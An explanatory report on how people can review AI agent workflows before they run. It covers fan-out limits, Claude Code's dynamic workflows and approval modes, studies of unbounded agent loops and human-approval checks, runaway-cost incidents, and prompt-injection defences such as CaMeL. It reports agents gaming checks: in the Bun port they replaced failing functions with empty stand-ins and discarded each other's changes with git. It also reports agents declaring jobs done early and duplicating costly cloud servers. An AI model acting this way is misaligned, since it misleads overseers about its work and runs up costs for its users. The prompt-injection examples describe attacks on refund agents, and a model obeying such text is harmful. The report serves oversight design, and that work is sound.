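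Review can also depend on the model's confidence, though this feature is still experimental. It works with *decision models*, which report a number for how clearly one option stood out. An ordinary language model reports no such number, so Airflow treats its choices as uncertain. In one example, a model deciding how to handle a failed task chose, with a confidence of 0.52, to alert an engineer. That option required 0.9, so the choice went to a person, who decided to rerun the task. The number doesn't measure the chance that the choice is right, so a wrong choice can score high and skip review.

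A developer can also make uncertain choices fail instead of sending them to a person. Airflow treats this failure like any other, so if the task has retries, it calls the model again. A choice that first fell below the threshold may then pass on a later attempt. A reviewer who wants the threshold to apply strictly has to check that this kind of failure doesn't trigger a retry.

For each decision, Airflow records the model's version, the model's choice, the final choice, the threshold, and who or what decided. This covers most of what Alnasir recommends keeping for an audit, but not the model's input.

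### Send and the Map state

LangGraph and Amazon's Step Functions also make copies during a run. In LangGraph, a routing function returns a list of `Send` objects, each with the name of a node and the input for one copy. In Step Functions, a *Map state* contains a small workflow and runs it once for each item. It has an *inline* mode for modest lists and a *distributed* mode for very large ones, in which each item or batch gets its own workflow run.

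| | Airflow | LangGraph's `Send` | Step Functions' Map state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the list | An earlier task's result, or the workflow file | The routing function, usually from the shared state | An array in the input; in distributed mode also files in Amazon's storage |
| Hard limit on copies | 1,024 per list by default, but not on the product of lists | None | Inline: no fixed number, but the run's history has a limit. Distributed: an optional cap on the items read |
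| What a reviewer sees | One task marked with brackets | One node, possibly without an arrow to it | One box with the repeated steps inside |

The limits also take effect at different times. Airflow checks a list against its limit before it makes any copies. A standard Step Functions run fails once its history reaches 25,000 events, and every item in an inline Map state adds several events. An order with thousands of items could therefore fail halfway, with some refunds paid and others not. In LangGraph, all copies start in the same super-step, so 1,000 payments use only one step of the recursion limit.

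Step Functions and LangGraph also let developers limit how many copies run at once. In Step Functions, an inline Map state runs at most about 40 iterations at a time, while a distributed one can run up to 10,000 workflows in parallel. As in Airflow, these limits affect how quickly the payments happen, not how many there are.

Step Functions' Map state is the clearest for a reviewer because the repeated steps have a visible boundary, and the reviewer can check whether approval is inside it or before it. A reviewer has to read the most code for `Send`, because its routing function can choose a different node for each item and bypass the path map. Without reading the code, the reviewer can't be sure which kind of step the run will copy. In Airflow and Step Functions, the template fixes the kind of step and its place in the order.

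In all three, the data still determines the number of copies and any arguments the developer hasn't fixed. A reviewer can calculate the most a run can pay out if the workflow rejects lists with more than ten items and the payment step rejects amounts over 50 dollars. With one payment per item and an idempotency key on each payment, that maximum is 500 dollars, whatever list the model or the customer produces.

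## What happens when a model writes the workflow for a single run

An Airflow file serves many runs, but in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model Claude can write a new program for a single task. Anyone reviewing the program before it runs must do so while the task waits. Anthropic released this feature, called *dynamic workflows*, in late May 2026. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, Claude writes an *orchestration script* in JavaScript, which a separate runtime executes. The script contains the loops and branches, and starts other agents to do the work. Yue and colleagues would class this as a structure that a model generates before execution.

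The argument for such scripts is that an agent working through a long job often stops early, while a loop in code goes through every item. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) gives the example of an agent that handles only 35 of the 50 items in a security review and declares the job done.

### Reading a script line by line

Anthropic's example script looks for security holes in *route handlers*, the functions in a web service that answer requests to particular addresses. Some of them may fail to check who is making the request. Without its opening block, which contains a name and a description, and with a few details changed, the script looks like this:

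```javascript
const routes = await agent("List every .ts file under src/routes/.",
                           { schema: FILE_LIST })

const reports = await pipeline(routes.files, file =>
  agent(`Audit ${file} for missing authentication checks.`))

return reports.filter(Boolean)
```

The opening statement starts one agent, and the reviewer can read its whole prompt. `FILE_LIST` stands for a description of the required answer, which is a list of strings named `files`. The runtime rejects answers in any other form, and the call fails after five unsuccessful attempts. But a list can have the right form and still omit a file or include one from another directory.

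The script can't read the disk, so an agent has to list the files. The reviewer can check how many to expect with a single shell command. If the directory has 50 files and the agent lists only 35, the loop will audit those 35 and finish, so the script doesn't prevent early stopping at the listing step. A user who wants to rule this out can save the workflow and supply the paths as input, which fixes their number and names before the run.

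`pipeline` then starts one agent for each name on the list. The reviewer knows every agent's instruction, apart from the file name, and that no audit starts before the list is complete. The reviewer doesn't know what each agent will do, because an agent told to audit a file may also edit it or run a command if its permissions allow. The session's usual permission checks apply to these agents, and the script adds no other restrictions.

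The last line uses `filter(Boolean)` to drop empty results. If the user stops an agent, or the agent hits an error it can't recover from, the runtime puts `null` in place of its report. The user could then receive 49 reports on 50 files, with no note of which file is missing. A reviewer who spots this can ask Claude for a version that also returns the names of the files without a report.

The runtime makes the script easier to review than ordinary code. It gives the script no access to files, the shell or libraries. A run can therefore change things only through its agents, so the reviewer can concentrate on the `agent()` calls. The runtime also executes the same text that the reviewer reads, so the text includes every route, whereas a LangGraph drawing can omit some.

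### What the user approves

When Claude Code asks for approval, it shows the planned phases of the run. The user can start the run, cancel it, or open the script first. A phase is only a title that the script uses to group agents in the progress display, so a phase called "Verify" may contain an agent that verifies nothing. A user who wants to review the workflow has to open the script.

Whether Claude Code asks at all depends on the permission mode:

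| Permission mode | When Claude Code asks before a workflow |
|---|---|
| Manual, or accept edits | Every run, unless the user has turned off the question for that workflow |
| Auto | The first launch only, or never if *ultracode* is on |
| Bypass permissions | Never |
| Non-interactive (`claude -p` or the Agent SDK) | Never; permission rules or the calling program decide |

*Ultracode* is a setting that has Claude plan a workflow for every substantial task without being asked. Including the word in a prompt also starts a workflow. Before version 2.1.210, the word could start one even from a pull request comment that another program had passed into the session. Now it works only in prompts the user types.

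In manual mode, a user can turn off the approval prompt only for a workflow that already has a name, such as a saved one. Claude Code always shows it for a script that Claude has just written. In auto mode, approving once also covers scripts that Claude hasn't written yet. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would use auto mode from August 14, so many users will see the approval prompt only once.

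Auto mode relies on a *classifier*, a model that examines each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic compared it with 1,053 paid testers by replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake, so developers may be more careful on real projects. The classifier looks for dangerous actions and doesn't review the workflow as a whole, so 900 harmless but unnecessary audits could all pass.

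### Whether people read before they approve

No study seems to have measured how often users open an orchestration script before approving it. Research on simpler approvals, such as individual permission requests from coding agents, is also recent. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and report that no earlier study had looked at how developers decide on these requests.

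The closest figures to a rejection rate for workflow scripts come from Anthropic's usage data, where users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of permission requests. The high rate for plans suggests that people read at least part of them. Approving a workflow is more like approving a plan than a single command, but Claude writes a plan for people to read and a script for a runtime to execute, so the 39% is a poor estimate for scripts.

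In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, such as running privileged commands. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Developers who inspected *diffs*, which show the changes between two versions of a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. Claude Code stores the script of every run, so a user can read only the differences between a new script and an earlier one. This might help, though the survey shows only a correlation between inspecting diffs and reviewing commands closely.

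A prompt that hides details makes careful approval harder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) identifies uninformative approval prompts in 31 of the 290 reports it analyses. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code is in that file. A list of a workflow's phases hides the workflow's script in the same way.

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), a user study of spreadsheet agents, recorded whether people mentioned a requirement after seeing the agent's plan or only after seeing its edits. A future experiment could apply this method to scripts. Researchers could also plant a defect in a script, such as the dropped reports in the route audit, and count how many users find it before the run.

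### Hard limits and advice

The runtime enforces some limits on a workflow, while other numbers in the settings only advise:

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Items in one fan-out call | 4,096 | The runtime rejects a longer list with an error |
| Agents in one run | 1,000 | Hard cap |
| Agents at once | 16 by default, adjustable up to 256 | Further agents wait |
| Size guideline | Fewer than 10 agents on most plans by default | Advice to Claude when it writes the script |
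| Large-workflow warning | More than 25 agents or 1.5 million projected tokens | A message; the run continues |

In the route audit, one agent lists the files, which leaves at most 999 agents for the audits. The fan-out call would accept a list of 2,000 files, but the run couldn't audit them all. For any script that uses at least one agent per item, the cap on agents is the stricter limit.

This cap is an effective bound on the number of agents, but not on the work each one does. An agent whose output stalls restarts up to five times, without a record of what it did before, and any files it changed stay changed. The cap applies to each run separately. With ultracode on, Claude may respond to one request with three workflows (one to understand the code, one to change it and one to check the change), which together could start 3,000 agents.

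A prompt calling for a larger workflow overrides the size guideline. The warning appears only once a run has grown large, and ultracode turns it off. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) recommends estimating token use beforehand by trying a workflow on a small part of the job. If auditing 10 files takes 600,000 tokens, auditing 300 similar files will take about 18 million. A user can also set a token cap by naming a budget in the prompt.

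### Reviewing one stage at a time

A workflow can't stop halfway to ask the user whether to continue. It pauses on its own only when an agent needs permission for a tool call or the account reaches a usage limit. In manual mode, a permission request can gate a single sensitive tool, such as payment, unless the user has already allowed it. If a person needs to sign off on a whole stage, Anthropic advises running each stage as its own workflow.

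Suppose the team also wants to repair the faulty route handlers. A single script could audit every file and start a repair agent for each problem. Before that run, the reviewer knows only that each problem will get one repair agent. If the audit is a separate workflow, it ends with a list, say 32 problems in 160 files. The reviewer can delete five false alarms and ask for a repair script that names the remaining 27. Before the repairs start, the reviewer can then check the exact number of agents, the files and the instruction for each, but not what each agent will change.

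If an audit takes six minutes, a repair takes ten, and 16 agents run at once, the audits take an hour and the repairs 20 minutes. A single script would need about the same 80 minutes of working time, so the second review mainly adds time spent waiting for the reviewer. If the audits finish at six in the evening and the reviewer looks at them at nine the next morning, the repairs start 15 hours late. One slow audit also delays every repair, because the reviewer needs the complete list.

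Splitting the job doesn't guarantee that anyone reviews the second script. In auto mode, Claude Code doesn't ask again after the first consent, so the repairs could start as soon as Claude has written the script. To review it before it runs, the user has to work in manual mode or tell Claude to stop after the audit. The reviewer should also compare the repair script with the approved list, because Claude has to carry the list over between workflows.

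A user can also stop a run, edit its script and relaunch it, but this may repeat finished work. The runtime returns saved results until it reaches an agent that failed, hadn't finished or has a different prompt. If that agent failed or its prompt changed, the runtime runs it and every later agent again. Suppose four agents pay refunds A, B, C and D, starting in that order, and the agent for B fails. After a relaunch, the agents for C and D run again even if they had already paid. Repeating an audit only uses more tokens, but each payment needs an idempotency key so that a repeated request doesn't pay the refund twice.

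### Fifty workflows in eleven days

The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, shows how such review works on a large job. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used about 50 dynamic workflows to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports 535,496 lines of Zig, 1,009,272 added lines in the final change, and a cost of about $165,000. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* instead gives roughly 750,000 lines of Rust. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, but his account also describes what went wrong.

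Sumner began with three of the 1,448 files. For each, one agent wrote the translation, two looked for mistakes and one applied the corrections. At four agents per file, the full set would need 5,792 agents, or at least six runs under the current cap.

About two minutes into the full run, agents began interfering with one another. They shared a copy of the code, and some ran git commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted changes. Sumner had Claude add a rule against such commands to the workflow and continued. Later, agents told to make the code compile replaced the functions causing errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner fixed this by changing the reviewing agents' instructions. The arrangement of writers and reviewers was sound in both cases, so to foresee these problems, someone reading the script beforehand would have had to predict how the agents would behave.

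Putting a rule in a prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Some of Bun's tests start about 10,000 processes or write gigabytes to disk, so Sumner used the operating system to limit memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

Most of Sumner's review therefore took place during and between runs. Sumner read the agents' output, had Claude edit the loops, and compared much of the Rust code with the original. Fifty workflows in 11 days is four or five a day, which one person can follow. Bun also had a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a language that didn't have to change. Even so, 19 known regressions got through, and the team has since fixed them all. A team without such a test suite would find it much harder to judge the result and would have more reason to read each script before it runs.

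### A similar feature from LangChain

*Introducing Dynamic Subagents in Deep Agents* (Runkle, Francis and Lovell, 2026) presents LangChain's version as the same idea as Claude Code's workflows. The model writes a short JavaScript program that starts other agents, but the developer configures the available kinds of agent beforehand. *Codex Dynamic Workflows* (Sébastien) also describes a prototype for the coding agent Pi.

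LangChain's *Use interpreters to dispatch and orchestrate Deep Agents subagents from code* includes a script that reviews the same kind of directory as Anthropic's example. The script gets the list of files from a search tool, which the developer has to allow, so no model can leave out a file. Runkle and colleagues say that a loop guarantees coverage. This is true of LangChain's script if the search pattern is right and every agent finishes. Anthropic's script, however, covers only the files that its first agent names.

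LangChain's agent writes and runs the script within its own turn, and the basic setup has no step where a person reads it. A reviewer can check the kinds of agent and the tools the script may call, but must assume the script can start any number of those agents, in any order.

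## What studies of agent code found

Most agent frameworks let developers limit a loop, but the documentation can't show whether developers do so. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 public agent projects for *infinite agentic loops*, which are paths that can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or other agents without an effective stopping condition. They confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects.

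### How IAL-Scan finds a loop without a bound

Their tool, IAL-Scan, reads a project's Python code without running it. One project it flagged, bisheng, has a function that sends requests to models from the company Moonshot. In simplified form, the function looks like this:

```python
while finish_reason is None or finish_reason == "tool_calls":
    result = call_model(messages)
    finish_reason = result.finish_reason
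    for call in result.tool_calls:
        if call.name == "$web_search":
            messages.append(result.message)
            messages.append(tool_message(call))
        else:
            break
return result
```

When the model's output includes a web search request, the function adds the request to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the finish reason is anything other than "tool_calls".

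IAL-Scan first extracts facts from the code, here a loop, the condition for continuing, a model call, a list that grows and an exit. In many projects the code contains no `while` because the framework does the looping, so IAL-Scan translates calls to eight frameworks into the same kinds of facts. For example, a conditional edge in LangGraph becomes a routing step, and a group chat in AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for conversations between agents, becomes a set of agents that can activate one another.

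IAL-Scan then connects the facts in a *dependence graph*, whose arrows show which step can lead to which. To find repetition, it computes the graph's *strongly connected components*, groups of nodes where every node can reach every other. Any loop lies inside one of these groups. It ignores exits and limits at this stage because they affect when a loop stops, not whether it exists. It drops groups that no agent can reach, groups that neither cost money nor accumulate data, and routine loops such as reading search results page by page.

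For each remaining group, IAL-Scan tests whether a limit covers the whole repeated path. Suppose one agent writes a report and another sends it back until satisfied. If the writer may take at most ten turns per draft, each draft will get finished, but the number of drafts has no limit. IAL-Scan would report the outer loop despite the limit inside it. In bisheng, the tool found no limit on rounds or tool calls and no timeout.

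A language model, GPT-5.5, then checks the code around each candidate and can dismiss candidates but not add them. This left 74 alerts. Two of the researchers read the code behind each alert and agreed on 94.6% of them before discussing the rest. They rejected six alerts, all for real loops with a limit that the tool had failed to recognise, such as a counter outside the loop or a framework's default of three rounds.

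### Why a model's decision to stop is not a bound

The loop in bisheng has an exit, which the model probably takes in most runs. IAL-Scan records this exit but doesn't count it as a bound, because a reviewer can't derive a maximum number of rounds from it.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of ending a loop in each round, regardless of what happened before. The average run then takes five rounds, but about 1.2% of runs take more than 20, and a run may exceed any number of rounds the reviewer picks.

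Real rounds also depend on one another. If a damaged record makes a tool fail in one round, the tool will probably fail again in the next and return the same error to the model. The chance of stopping may therefore be lowest when the loop is making no progress. This can happen in bisheng when the model calls a tool other than web search. The `break` exits only the inner loop, and the finish reason is still "tool_calls". The function then sends the model the same conversation again, so a model that always gives the same answer to the same input would never leave the outer loop.

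The 68 confirmed cases fall into six patterns:

| Pattern | Cases | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error, with no cap | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls, with no cap | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents, with no turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loops with no effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that start the agent again | 7 | 2 |
| Agents that run, delegate to or evaluate other agents | 5 | 4 |

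Retries rank first on the list, perhaps because developers think of them as error handling rather than loops. In the LiteRAG project, a planner keeps asking a model for a plan until the program can parse the answer. The code discards the parsing error, so every malformed answer leads to another paid call and nobody sees a failure.

An assistant published by NVIDIA has a function that calls a model inside a `while True` loop. If the answer is empty, the function adds the instruction "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and calls the model again. The function takes a state and returns an update, as a LangGraph node does. If it runs as a node, LangGraph's recursion limit can't stop the loop, because the limit counts super-steps and the whole loop runs within one.

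LangGraph accounts for 23 of the 68 cases, more than any other framework. Its recursion limit eventually ends a loop that runs between nodes. Hou and colleagues accept a framework's default limit as a bound, so most of the 23 are probably loops inside a node, but their totals don't separate the two kinds of loop.

### Why 68 cases don't give a failure rate

The 0.7% figure (47 of 6,549 projects) doesn't establish what share of agent projects have an unbounded loop, partly because nobody knows how many loops the tool missed.

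Hou and colleagues looked for cases IAL-Scan had missed by giving the same task to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and to a model that read files one at a time. These produced alerts at 239 places where IAL-Scan had reported nothing, and seven were genuine. The comparison covered only the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had found at least one candidate, and nobody checked a sample of the other 6,285. The researchers describe manually reviewing IAL-Scan's 74 alerts and the extra alerts from the other two methods, but not the 266 candidates that GPT-5.5 dismissed, so some of those could also be genuine.

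The result also depends on the model that does the dismissing. In an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one component at a time, the researchers measured what each part of IAL-Scan contributes:

| Version | Candidates | Alerts | Confirmed cases among the alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 340 | 74 | 68 |
| Without dismissal by a model | 340 | 340 | 68 |
| Without knowledge of the frameworks | 910 | 276 | 61 |
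| Without the test for agent activity in the loop | 1,453 | 87 | 62 |
| Without the bound check | 365 | 70 | 60 |
| Without the filter for harmless loops | 696 | 103 | 62 |

Adding the model raises the share of alerts that are confirmed cases from one in five to more than nine in ten. Three runs of the complete version started from the same 340 candidates, but the number of confirmed cases among the alerts fell from 68 to 64 and then to 60. Removing a component gave between 60 and 62, which is within the range of those identical runs. The ablation is therefore good evidence that knowledge of the frameworks prevents false alarms, but weak evidence that any component helps find more genuine cases. Other models did worse than GPT-5.5, and one kept only 41 of the 68 confirmed cases.

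Removing the bound check, the central part of the method, added only 25 candidates, probably because of the choice of projects. All 264 had at least one candidate in the complete version, so the experiment excluded every project in which the bound check had cleared all the loops.

A confirmed case is also weak evidence of what happens in operation, because the researchers confirmed cases by reading code. A loop without a bound may still end after three rounds almost every time. The sample consists of public Python projects with at least one star on GitHub, which may differ a lot from the agents that companies run. The study shows that such loops exist in real projects across all eight frameworks, including one from NVIDIA, and that a program can find many of them before a run.

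### A human step somewhere in the graph

A reviewer of the refund workflow cares at least as much about approval as about loops. Agentproof, the graph checker from Xavier and colleagues, tests for a human step, among other things. It proves properties of a graph, so a program must first extract that graph from the developer's code.

Agentproof does this for four frameworks. LangGraph already has explicit nodes and arrows. In CrewAI, where agents with assigned roles work through a list of tasks, Agentproof infers the arrows from the order of the tasks. For AutoGen it uses the order in which agents speak, and for Google's ADK it flattens a hierarchy of agents.

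Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows they had written themselves. Five had structural defects. In one of these, normal-priority emails reached a drafting step that had no arrow to the sending step. In another, brainstorming agents took turns forever. Ten of the 18 workflows had no human step. Xavier and colleagues point out that they included typical defects on purpose, so these proportions are not estimates for workflows in production.

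Whether all ten workflows needed a person is also debatable. The researchers report 75% precision for this check, with one false alarm, and exclude debatable cases from the calculation. That implies three clear violations and six debatable ones. A missing approval may be a sensible choice in a low-risk internal tool, and a reviewer can't tell from the graph alone whether it is.

The standard check is much weaker than the gate-coverage search because it passes any graph that contains a human step. The refund workflow passes with the small-refund branch, even though refunds under 50 dollars never reach the approver. It would still pass if the only human step came after payment, or on a branch for complaints. The quick-start example that Xavier and colleagues publish with the software turns this check on with `require_human=True`. Someone who reads that setting as "a person must approve" could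 easily trust it too much. Gate coverage is a separate option that requires the developer to list the sensitive tools.

Both checks need to know which steps involve a person. For LangGraph, Agentproof looks for the word "human" in the name of the node. A node called `manager_approval` therefore counts as a model call, and the developer gets a false alarm. The opposite mistake is worse. Suppose the refund workflow has a node called `humanize_reply`, in which a model makes the draft sound friendlier:

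read → draft → humanize_reply → pay

The naming rule labels this node a human step. The gate-coverage search deletes it, finds no path to payment, and approves the workflow even though no person sees anything. The soundness proof is still correct because it assumes that the labels are right. Xavier and colleagues plan to look instead for LangGraph's interrupt markers, which pause a run before or after a given node. They consider an explicit label from the developer the most reliable method.

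Agentproof's extraction also recovered every node and arrow in a test on 27 small examples. These were simplified stand-ins for framework code, so real projects may be harder. For instance, if a LangGraph node chooses its successor with an undeclared `Command`, the compiled graph has no arrow for Agentproof to extract. A graph that changes during a run needs a new check after each change.

### A deployment rule with the wrong order

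Agentproof can also check rules about the order of events. Xavier and colleagues wrote 15 such rules and tried them on ten random runs of each workflow. Searching every path through the graphs revealed one violation that the random runs had missed, a draft email without a human review.

One of the 15 rules is meant to ensure that software deployments have approval:

`tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`

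The `F` stands for "in the future". This is the ready-made pattern that would let a first payment through without approval, here applied to deployments. Its automaton is idle at the start and waits for an approval after each deployment:

| Events in the run | State at the end | Violation reported |
|---|---|---|
| approve, deploy | waiting | no |
| deploy, approve | idle | no |
| deploy | waiting | no |
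| deploy, deploy | violated | yes |

A single deployment passes even if it is approved only afterwards or not at all. If Agentproof also treated a run that ends in the waiting state as a violation, the result would be worse, because the correct order in the top row would fail and the reverse order below it would still pass.

The rule language can express the right order with some effort. Its pattern `a U b` requires *a* at every step until *b* occurs. The language doesn't allow "not deploy" in place of *a*, but events recorded during a run can carry tags. If the developer tags every event except a deployment as `safe`, the rule `safe U tool:approve` forbids any deployment before the first approval. Joining it to the original rule with `AND` requires a fresh approval before every deployment. For a check before the run, the gate-coverage search can replace the added rule.

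Xavier and colleagues based their rules on published requirements, this one on an auditing standard for managing software changes. The standard, the rule's name and its formula look plausible together, so the mistake is easy to miss.

### When the reviewed file is only part of the agent

IAL-Scan and Agentproof both start from program code, but developers often put some of an agent's settings in a separate configuration file, commonly in YAML, a plain-text format. These files are attractive for review because they are short and easy to read. Liu, whose calculus λ_A describes bounded loops, checked 835 of them from GitHub and found that 94.1% were incomplete on their own, lacking something an agent needs, such as a prompt, a model or a tool for ending its loop.

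Most of these agents are not necessarily broken. More than half of the files (441) are for CrewAI, where developers define the tools in Python, so the YAML file is incomplete by design. Among the other 394 files, the proportion was still 87.6%, but their missing parts may also be elsewhere.

The most common error, in 483 files, was the lack of a tool for ending the loop. Liu found other ways to stop in most of these files: 300 use a framework that has its own logic for ending a run, and 95 set a limit on the number of rounds. Liu found no stopping mechanism in the remaining 88 files, about a tenth of the total. This number is more useful than 94.1%, though some of these agents could still have a limit in their Python code.

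Liu picked 50 errors at random from the files for other frameworks and read the surrounding repositories to find out how often the missing part was elsewhere. The part was missing in 27 cases and supplied by Python code or an environment variable in the other 23, so the precision of the check was 54% (95% confidence interval 40% to 67%). For empty prompts, precision was only 39%, because many developers write their prompts in Python.

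Liu then extended the tool to read the Python code as well. On the same 50 errors, this removed 22 of the 23 false alarms and raised precision to 96%. On a larger sample of 175, precision rose from 51% to 100%. The 100% figure needs some caution because, for the 75 CrewAI cases in that sample, Liu relied on general knowledge of how the framework works instead of inspecting each file.

In 23 of the errors Liu sampled, the configuration's meaning was split between YAML and Python. Liu concludes that nearly half of production configurations are split this way, but the sample was of errors, not of all configurations. The cases still give a reviewer reason to worry. Suppose the YAML file for a refund agent lists a lookup tool and an approval tool, and a Python module adds the payment tool when the program starts. A gate-coverage check on the file will pass because the file contains no payment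 step.

A reviewer should ask for the graph the framework builds after loading all the files, and for the values that environment variables and the calling program supply, such as LangGraph's recursion limit.

### Runaway loops in operation

Public bug reports show that loops of this kind occur in widely used software. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 255 reports about Codex, Google's Gemini-CLI, LangChain and CrewAI. They selected bugs that appear only when the model gives a particular answer and the surrounding software handles it badly. In 33 of these reports, the agent repeated the same or an equivalent action until it reached a limit or the user stopped it.

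In one bug report, Gemini-CLI tried to replace text that didn't exactly match anything in the file. The edit failed, and the agent read the file again, tried a similar edit and failed again. Gemini-CLI often returns a tool's error to the model so that the model can correct the mistake, and 13 of its 29 bugs with faulty tool arguments caused loops. LangChain usually raises an exception instead, and 11 of its 12 such bugs caused crashes. Unlike a crash, a loop keeps using resources, so a developer who wants the agent to repair its own mistakes should also cap the number of attempts.

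In another report, a Codex agent started a second agent with a copy of its own conversation. The second agent overlooked the message assigning it a smaller task, behaved as if it were in charge, and tried to start more agents. When this happens, a limit on depth gives a poor estimate of cost. The study counts the reports but gives no costs. It covers only issues that attracted enough discussion, so it can't show how often agents loop.

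The evidence on costs is only anecdotal. One of the more detailed accounts appears in InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), which draws on a write-up by the network engineer Lan Tian. In May 2026, someone gave an agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and asked it to scan DN42, a hobbyist network. The agent selected five large servers for the job, then applied its setup template repeatedly and duplicated the whole installation. The owner noticed a day later, when the card was charged $6,531.30. Amazon later reduced the charge to $1,894. Community members estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough.

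A limit on rounds might have reduced this bill, but servers keep costing money after the loop that started them ends. A spending alert would have come late, since Amazon's billing data can lag by up to 24 hours. InfoQ recommends account rules that block large servers, and these rules work regardless of the structure of the agent's graph.

The most expensive loop is also harder to verify. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and its security company Mandiant. An agent at an unnamed financial company was correcting accounting records when it met an empty value that its formatting tool couldn't handle. It kept trying, made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, ran up about 50,000 dollars in charges and disrupted live transactions. At roughly 3.30 dollars per call, a cap of 100 calls would have limited the charges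 to about 330 dollars.

Other widely reported overruns may not involve a loop. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* reports that Amazon took five months to notice that a job for matching authors to products had gone 860% over budget. The article mentions retry loops as a common cause of such bills but doesn't attribute this bill to one. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent*, reports that an agent belonging to Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, wasted $1,000 in a weekend, but doesn't establish why.

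In the Maxio case, Jenkins had set up the agent's payments with a prepaid balance that charged another 1,000 dollars to a card whenever it ran out (Churchill, 2026, *The token wallet that refilled itself*). The agent could keep spending for as long as the card worked, but a reviewer who saw "1,000 dollars" in the settings might have taken it for a spending limit.

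## What experiments with hostile input show about plans fixed in advance

A damaged record can accidentally send an agent into an endless loop, and someone who writes part of what the agent reads can misdirect it deliberately. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in content that a language model processes, and the model follows them instead of performing its assigned task. The customer who tells a refund system to ignore its instructions and pay 1,000 dollars is attempting one. Attackers can also plant these instructions in a web page, email or database record that the agent opens later.

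In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can reliably protect against prompt injection while they depend on the current kind of language model. They recommend restricting what an agent can do once it has read untrusted text. In their *plan-then-execute* pattern, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. For example, if a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then send one email to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can change the text of the email.

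### From a request to a program

CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), replaces the list with a program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how its parts work together. A planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program. A *quarantined* model reads untrusted content when the program calls it, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can check rules before each tool call.

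Suppose an employee asks for refunds on the damaged items in case 812 and wants to approve any refund of 50 dollars or more. The planning model could write this program before any model has read the customer's message:

```python
message = read_message(812)
card = load_card(812)
claims = extract("List each damaged item and its price.", message)
for claim in claims:
    if claim.price < 50 or approve(claim):
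        pay(card, claim.price)
```

`extract` passes the message to the quarantined model, which returns a list of items and prices. `approve` prompts the employee for approval. If the message also contains an instruction to email the customer database to a stranger, the quarantined model may try to follow it. But that model can't send email, and no step in the program does.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property *control-flow integrity*, a term from software security. They define a *control-flow plan* as a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order based on the data. An agent has control-flow integrity if every run stays within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can select among the plan's existing branches but can't add new ones.

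The program is a template for a single run, and the employee could read it beforehand. Checking it automatically is harder. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), CaMeL's restricted version of Python keeps features that hinder analysis before a run, such as exceptions that redirect the program.

### What the customer's message still decides

In the refund program, data from the message determines which branch runs, how often the loop repeats and the size of each payment. Suppose the customer bought a single lamp for 20 dollars, but the message lists thirty damaged items at 49 dollars each. Every price is under 50 dollars, so the loop pays 1,470 dollars without asking the employee. Each payment follows a path in the plan, so the agent still has control-flow integrity. False claims in the message are enough to cause this, without a hidden instruction.

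A reviewer can spot this problem in the code, where the list and the prices both come from the message. The company could instead take them from its own order record and have the quarantined model report only which of those items the customer describes as damaged. A false message could then cost the company at most the value of the order. The guarantee is the same for both programs, so a reviewer still has to check what each branch, loop and argument depends on.

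### Labels on values and branches

CaMeL can also enforce such requirements during the run, because the interpreter labels each value with its sources. A rule for the payment tool might accept an amount only if it comes from the company's records. The interpreter would then block all thirty payments.

Good rules are hard to write in advance. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) discusses CaMeL's rule for bank transfers in a benchmark. The rule requires that the recipient come only from the user and be allowed to see the other details of the transfer. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the rule blocks the payment because the recipient's details are in the email. If a user asks the agent to pay Joe back for flowers, the agent may look up the price on the web, where a hostile page could inflate it. The rule permits that payment because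 it restricts the recipient but not the source of the amount.

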